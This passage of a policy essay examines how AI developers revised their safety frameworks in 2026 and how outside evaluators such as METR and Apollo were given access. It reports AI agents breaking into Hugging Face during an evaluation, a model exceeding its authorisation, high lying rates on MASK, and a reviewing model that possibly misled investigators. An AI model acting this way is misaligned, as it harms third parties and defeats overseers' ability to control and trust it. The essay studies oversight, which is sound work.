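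The threshold for automated research changed even more often. Anthropic had been finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold, and it dropped that threshold in the February 2026 rewrite. It kept a higher one for dramatic acceleration, reached when a model could fit two years of past AI progress into one. In April, after readers commented, the company explained that it meant overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity.

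There is a large difference between doubling researchers' productivity and fitting two years of progress into one. In an example by Anthropic, developers in a normal year triple both their computing power and how efficiently they use it, for a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers could become twice as productive without producing anything like that, because experiments also need computers and time.

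In July Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if progress stays steady or slows, even when progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress to fourfold a year, but the company's AI models kept it at ninefold. The company would be relying heavily on its models, yet they would not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue at the same rate, while the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. It also admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

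The three versions in five months might reflect an honest attempt to define something nobody has seen, though they could also be read as evasion. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", which can oblige Anthropic to commission a full outside review, so a narrower definition postpones that duty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each of the two revised thresholds, so the company did not hide the changes.

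### Rules that companies kept but did not follow

xAI had the clearest rule of the four, because a percentage leaves little to interpret. It published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK against a limit of 50%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models a week earlier, when it published the rule.

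xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit only makes sense if it is the rate of lying. The result recalls the pollution readings in Gujarat that clustered just under the legal limit, although a single score can't form a cluster. Even a perfectly accurate 49% would mean that a model can lie in nearly half of the test cases and still pass. A precise number made the breach easy to see but did nothing to make the limit adequate.

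In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's rules required safeguards at that level against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording of the rule was ambiguous and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

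OpenAI deserves some credit for applying the High level at all and for publicly admitting the difficulty. But if the duty depends on an ability that nobody can measure, the company never has to conclude that the duty applies. OpenAI may have interpreted the rule sincerely, since people often discover what a rule should have said only when they first have to use it, but nobody outside the company could decide the matter before the release.

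Google faced a similar question that month. Its framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers from the order of events, not from any admission by Google, that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, users had access for seven days to a model for which Google had published no evaluation.

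### How Anthropic gave up the pause

The promise to pause was the best-known part of any safety framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions of the policy kept the idea and added detail. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic even committed to preparing its staff for a possible pause.

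The version of 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old demands remain mostly as recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will match them. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and even one is careless, which is roughly the race most people expect.

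In April the company added that it might pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It had always been free to pause. The addition may accurately reflect its intentions, but an outsider can't use it to determine in advance when the company would have to pause.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the highest levels of security might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a finding by the research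 organisation RAND that SL5, RAND's strictest security level, was "currently not possible".

The ambiguity is well documented, and Anthropic had complained about it before the rewrite, but it doesn't explain why the pause had to be dropped. Under the old policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic could have kept that rule and applied it more often, at a higher cost.

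The RAND example proves less than it seems to, because Anthropic's own new recommendations call for security roughly in line with SL4, one level below the example's SL5, even at their most demanding threshold. SL4 may also be very hard to achieve, but Anthropic did not show that it was impossible. The company reported that it had met ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost. It kept the rule while compliance was affordable and removed it before the expensive level took effect, as the reputation condition would predict. It also said so openly, and it declined to define the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them.

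Anthropic changed its policy in the same week that the US defence secretary gave it an ultimatum to relax its safeguards or lose a $200 million contract. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that any link between the two was unclear. The dispute with the Pentagon was about AI-controlled weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, neither of which the pause commitment covered. A rewrite of this size would also have taken longer than a few days, so the timing is weak evidence that the ultimatum caused the change.

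Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a better argument for the change. According to Gallagher, he said the old rules created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. A company that does not have to stop when it finds a danger may be more willing to look for one, so the new policy could produce more honest reports. But, as in Gujarat, honest reports help only as far as somebody acts on them, and under the new policy a report of danger triggers much less action automatically.

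### Would one company's pause make the world safer?

Anthropic's central claim is that pausing when others don't could do harm. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A calculation with assumed numbers shows what this claim depends on.

Suppose three careless developers each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, a careful one has a 2% chance, and these risks are independent. The total risk is 1 − 0.95³ × 0.98, or about 16.0%. If the careful developer stops, the risk falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. Its pause therefore reduces the total risk unless it raises each rival's chance above about 5.6%. That could happen if the rivals lose the benefit of its safety research, or if governments and customers no longer have a better example to point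 to.

If the fourth developer were as careless as the others, its rivals' risk would have to rise to about 6.6% before its pause did any harm. The argument is therefore most convincing for a company that is much safer than its competitors. But outsiders hoped to learn from a company's safety framework whether it was that safe, so a company that weakens its framework for this reason is asking them to assume that it is.

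The record also supports the argument less than its prominence suggests. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that a situation in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in the July version. More importantly, its old policy already provided for that situation. A footnote in the 2025 versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

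That footnote allowed Anthropic to make an exception if a condition was met and it accepted a small burden. Rather than waiting for the condition to be met, Anthropic removed the general duty in advance, on the grounds that the situation was likely enough to prepare for. This has some merit, since a company will probably rewrite its rules better calmly than during an emergency. But it meant that Anthropic acted on a prediction about competitors instead of evidence about them, and outsiders lost the chance to check whether the condition had been met. A reader of the old policy could also understandably have thought the promise was unconditional, because the opening lines described a public commitment and the exception appeared many pages later.

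OpenAI's clause of April 2025 is closer to Anthropic's old footnote. Before it relaxes anything, OpenAI has to confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies have such clauses, one developer's release may give a second a reason to relax, and the second's release may do the same for a third, even though none of them wanted lower standards.

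Anthropic's own account of the previous years contains some evidence against this pessimism. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies later copied its filters against biological weapons. Competitors sometimes follow a careful company when the precaution is not too burdensome. Nobody knows whether they would also have paused if it had, because no company had tried a long pause. By November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

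### Astra and the cost of the Critical level

The best evidence that a company will delay its own work after an unwelcome result comes from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra. It then paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said Astra was its first model at that level. It had also kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August.

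OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to choose a less restrictive label for Astra, and the threshold was vague enough to allow it. It still chose the label that brought the heaviest duties and the most public alarm. It then limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and did not sell them to customers. The version it released to the public refused advanced cyber requests.

It is less certain whether OpenAI followed its framework. The April 2025 version required a halt to development at the Critical level, but in August the company stopped only some of the work. OpenAI could argue that the halt was not yet due, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as "has reached". On that reading, the duty to halt began on 1 September. OpenAI started releasing the model on 3 September, so the rule that looked the most severe in any framework would have stopped development for at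 most two days.

A more generous reading is that OpenAI began to comply early, and that the stronger controls of August were the missing safeguards. The framework allowed this, because the halt ended once safeguards existed. But in that case OpenAI worked out the requirement, applied it and declared it met within about four weeks, while its most valuable product was waiting. The safeguards may have been excellent, but the framework published in 2025 did not specify in advance what they had to be.

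The reasons for a change are also hard to separate. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and planned to revise its framework. An attack on another company is a clear lesson, so this revision is more plausibly a result of learning than most. An incident can lead to stricter rules, but it also gives a company a publicly acceptable reason to replace a rule it has just found burdensome. Only comparing each old duty with its replacement can show whether the company tightened its rules or loosened them.

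Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This was a real sacrifice, but it is only indirect evidence about the framework, because a tendency to exceed instructions is not among the fields for which OpenAI had set capability thresholds. The company may have acted out of caution, or because another incident so soon after Hugging Face would have hurt it more than a delay. Either way the decision protected the public, but neither motive shows that OpenAI would obey a written rule when a delay would hurt the company more than a release.

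Anthropic may have faced a comparable decision. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its safety framework shortly before selling shares to the public. If that is accurate, Anthropic announced bad news about its models while investors were watching closely. But the account is second-hand, and activating a rule is a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model because of it.

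### The rules that became stricter

Most of the rules that Anthropic strengthened in 2026 concern access to information. Besides giving the trust more power over outside reviews, it gave employees more ways to report breaches of the policy and required itself to disclose redactions. It weakened one such rule in July. It had promised the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and it now promises it to at least 200 people. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely.

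These changes are useful because informed trustees and employees can make a danger harder to ignore. They also burden a company much less than holding back a model does. Over the same period, the rules on when to stop became weaker or more conditional. This pattern fits a company that wants to be open without binding itself, and Anthropic describes its new approach in much the same way.

Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it grades itself, in place of hard commitments. It acknowledges the temptation to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it, and says it will try not to. The early record is good. One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. In February 2026 the company had only moderate confidence that it could succeed by January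 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September.

This is some evidence that a promise without penalties can have value. But Anthropic chose goals it considered achievable, and better tests for jailbreaks also protect its products and reputation, much as preventing accidents benefited the members of Responsible Care. A stronger test would be a goal that a company could meet only by delaying a profitable model.

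### What a grade of C+ can and cannot tell

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, grades the leading companies in its AI Safety Index. For the 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, based on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got higher than a C+ in the 2026 index. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

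The dated texts support that description for Anthropic's pause and its insider rule. They support it less clearly for Google DeepMind's threshold, because even the direction of that change is debatable. An index hides these differences by reducing them to a single letter grade. It also can't easily distinguish a company that drops a test because it is unworkable from one that drops a test because it is inconvenient, since the documents show the same change in both cases. And a developer that never made a serious promise has none to weaken, so counting weakened commitments can make the developers that committed to the least look better than they are.

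The institute is not neutral either. Techkoll reports that the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, have publicly criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself. The grades may still be right, and the panel's experts may well disagree with the institute that invites them. But the index is better read as informed criticism than as a measurement.

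## What happened when AI companies let outside evaluators in

Critics who grade an AI company from its public documents see only what the company chose to publish. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let a few outsiders see more. There are only a handful of cases, and the company being evaluated set most of the terms, so they can't show what outside evaluation achieves in general. But the evaluators described those terms in unusual detail, and their accounts show where a company keeps control over an outside evaluation.

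In early 2026, four developers gave their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR decided what to conclude, but the companies could withhold much of the evidence that readers would need to judge its conclusions.

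### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, about two weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an independent inquiry. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, conducted it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' access as carefully as it describes the incident.

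The evaluators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. After their second report noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them for two more days in the middle of the month. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts showing what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simpler and broader search, some of them duplicates, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have relied on roughly a fifth of that evidence.

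The investigators then checked how complete the larger set was by taking 100 random messages that the agents had exchanged and looking for each sender among the transcripts. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts had small gaps. Unlike the back-checks in Gujarat, this check involved no independent measurement, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

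The investigators also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said its own researchers could not use either. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. In July METR had described what a thorough inquiry would need, including, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they did not have the training data. They could establish much of what had happened, but not why training had produced agents that behaved this way. METR had argued that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

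There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using free computing credits worth about $400,000. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also say they could not have done the inquiry in the time available without such help. An outside evaluator is less independent than its legal status suggests if it depends on the company's own product to read the evidence.

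### What the inquiry left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the period under review at 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had behaved in similar ways during training since May and compromised more of its systems after 13 July, but the inquiry did not cover these events. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound or whether its planned remedies would be enough.

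The scope therefore mostly covered questions about the agents and left out many about the company. This may have been a sensible way to get quick answers during an emergency, but the report is not an independent review of OpenAI's conduct.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* objects that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to one week. The formal period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the criticism is nearly right in practice. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered the full two months in less depth. The investigators did not see it before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

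### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The public version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

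OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of these changes probably improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems best. But only the final version is public, so readers can't distinguish the changes that clarified the report from those that softened it.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge in a footnote that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

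METR took no payment from OpenAI, so unlike Strausz's certifiers, it had no future fees to protect, but it could still lose future access. OpenAI did not have to make any threat for the investigators to think about that risk. They had an unselfish reason to want to keep their access, because the public learns very little about such incidents if companies stop inviting outsiders. The disclosure is admirable, but readers, like the estimators in the coin-jar experiment, can't tell how much to discount what they are told. In Gujarat, random assignment removed the pressure on auditors to get invited back, because no plant could refuse to have an auditor return.

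In the same weeks, METR and Redwood also carried out a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes much tighter terms for this work. Each organisation sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site and supplied with devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary ten weeks after the work ended, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. They said they expected more transparency in future. They could tell readers about redactions in their other OpenAI report that summer, so these rights depended on what each side had negotiated.

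### Promises of independence

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and proposed embedded assessors as the first step. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access to non-public systems and records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea and promised assessors "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the technical case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. But some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using a model internally, as happened with Hugging Face. These risks may also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the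 model. An outsider who receives only a finished model can't find out whether anyone was monitoring it three months earlier.

On 22 September OpenAI published its own principles for outside safety assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that they are built around the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. OpenAI wants assessors to examine whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Assessors should reach their own conclusions, but companies get time to fix the problems they find before publication and may request redactions.

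Giving a company time to fix a security flaw before publishing the finding is reasonable, because attackers could use the details. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that the company broke its own rule. Publishing that would not put anyone in danger, and the delay might last until after the model's release.

### The dispute over editorial control

Editorial control is the power to approve, alter or withhold what an evaluator publishes. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". On 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over publications. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October. One of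 them said Anthropic's position in some of its talks seemed to have changed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The monitoring review whose summary appeared nine days later did not follow this practice, although OpenAI had agreed to the review's terms earlier in the year.

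The companies say they fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, a legitimate concern because a few specialist groups work with several competing developers. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that, to judge a risk, an evaluator may need information the company considers a trade secret. In an example from the Hugging Face report, OpenAI treated part of the main model's training history as intellectual property, although anyone trying to explain the agents' behaviour would want to know it.

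One remedy under discussion was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it could also make evaluators more dependent. Strausz's argument for outside certifiers relied on their having several clients, and an evaluator with a single host would have no other access to fall back on. It also could not compare how two companies handle the same problem. And there are few evaluators to share out. METR's chief executive has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

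### What Anthropic granted

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR researchers access close to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

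These terms are much better than those at OpenAI in the summer, but METR is the only evaluator that has them. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only those in the top tier have access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

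Starting new evaluators on narrow terms is a normal precaution, but this arrangement lets Anthropic veto an evaluator's first report and then decide whether that evaluator advances to the next tier. Evaluators that want to advance therefore have a reason to be agreeable at first.

The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Krell's employer sells security services, but the Hugging Face inquiry supports his point, since three people had more data than they could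 read and had to trust an AI model to read it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. All four have narrower tasks than the September promise suggested.

Apollo's are the most fully described. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, a team of six will spend four months at the company and assess four claims:

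- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

This test is more demanding than a general review because evidence could show any of these claims to be false. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

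METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR chooses its own priorities within that run and can test copies of the model saved at different stages. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another review of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for weaknesses in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

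Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and in ISO/IEC terms it may well be a first-party activity. The work could still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent reason to trust them.

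A month earlier, METR had published the terms it considered adequate for alignment assessments, which would look for the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's agents. The table compares the September promises and METR's October proposals with what each company granted.

| | September promises | METR's October proposals | OpenAI's November agreements | Anthropic's terms for METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
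| Scope | How the company builds, trains and deploys models | The worst plausible outcomes from the developer's agents | A specific task for each assessor; for METR, mainly one training run | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Systems | Like an employee's access | Ideally, the code and infrastructure available to an employee studying similar questions | Selected models, data and records | Roughly what internal risk teams have, with three exclusions |
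| Staff | Assessors can speak with employees | Private interviews | For Apollo and Transluce, people OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues |
| Redactions and disputes | No editorial control over key findings | Openness about redactions and limits on access | For Apollo, confidential material only; it can explain the effect | Narrow categories only; METR can object publicly |
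| Publication | Evaluators publish their findings | Timely | Two reports from Apollo; Goodfire mainly informs OpenAI | METR publishes without a veto |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's work was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to the magazine Mother Jones. The magazine also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

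### Talking to staff

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, raised the most specific objections in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Access to employees matters because they can tell an evaluator what it has overlooked. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. The employee with the most awkward information may not be on the company's list, and is unlikely to speak freely once the company knows about the conversation.

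Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no records of the shutdown, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

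Readers can still learn something from a visible refusal. Suppose one in five staff statements is damaging, and OpenAI declines to confirm 80% of the damaging ones and, for reasons of secrecy, 20% of the harmless ones. A refusal then raises the probability that the statement was damaging from 20% to 50%. If OpenAI declined every request, the probability would stay at 20%. The right to disclose refusals is therefore valuable only if OpenAI usually confirms harmless statements.

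A dispute from the autumn may make employees more cautious still. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Balesni has an interest in his own account. He says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Employees who believe him will be careful with evaluators even if he is wrong about why he was dismissed.

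OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. OpenAI is right that there are no standards, and that is a fair reason to begin with a pilot. But it does not explain why the pilot offers less than Altman promised, since there were no standards when he made the promise either. METR's proposal had also been public for a month, and OpenAI knew it well enough to say that its own terms were narrower.

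Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but he reasonably concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI said they supported its commitments under the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in late September. To Mowshowitz, its silence about Altman's stronger pledge looks like a retreat. A public promise is a kind of standard that a company writes for itself, and two months after making this one, OpenAI applied a looser standard without announcing the change.

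### Who chooses the examiner

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic chose was Faculty, consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Evaluators who published an open letter on minimum conditions had argued against such commercial ties.

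In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a large firm with many clients and could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small nonprofit could survive losing its access. But Accenture presumably earns more when its customers adopt Claude, so it is hard to see such a partner as a third party in the sense that ISO/IEC intend.

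A company that can choose its evaluators can also turn one down. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) gives no reason for the decision, but reports fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review such models. On the same day, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had investigated OpenAI's incident, so it was clearly willing to be examined. It may have had good grounds for preferring one evaluator to another. But the institute has a kind of independence that METR and Faculty lack, because it does not need Anthropic's business to survive, and under a voluntary system Anthropic could decline its review without explaining why.

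On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. Anthropic had given up its veto, and the assessment did not obviously promote the company, although Anthropic has been more open to regulation than most of its rivals.

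Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on development decisions. METR examined acceleration, for which Anthropic had published three versions of its threshold in five months. METR could publish its own estimate of the acceleration, but Anthropic still decided how much would oblige it to act.

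## What independent verification requires

Independent verification requires more than the freedom to publish, which METR obtained at Anthropic. The failures in other industries, from the invented pollution readings to S&P's quiet change of formula, suggest seven conditions for an outside check.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | How much depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The company cannot change the standard alone | It drops a requirement it is about to fail | Strengthens a verdict, as long as the company also reports results under the old wording |
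| Every change comes with notice, reasons, an entry in a public log and results under the old version | A pass under a loosened rule looks like any other pass | Results under the old version are essential if the company can amend the rule; the rest strengthens |
| Somebody else selects and pays the evaluator | The company finds a lenient evaluator or drops a strict one | It is essential that the company cannot punish a bad verdict, and this is the surest way to prevent it |
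| The evaluator sees non-public evidence | The verdict rests on what the company chose to show | Essential |
| The evaluator can publish its findings and state what the company withheld | The public hears only good news | Essential |
| Another body checks the evaluator | Nobody notices a careless or captured evaluator | Strengthens |
| A failed check has a consequence fixed in advance | Everybody knows about a danger and nobody acts | Unnecessary for believing the verdict, essential for expecting anyone to act on it |

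### How the conditions work

An outside body can control amendments without writing the standard. The company, which knows its models best, can draft changes that take effect only if the body agrees. The same body should decide what unclear rules mean. OpenAI decided for itself that an ambiguous rule did not cover GPT-5.3-Codex, without amending the rule.

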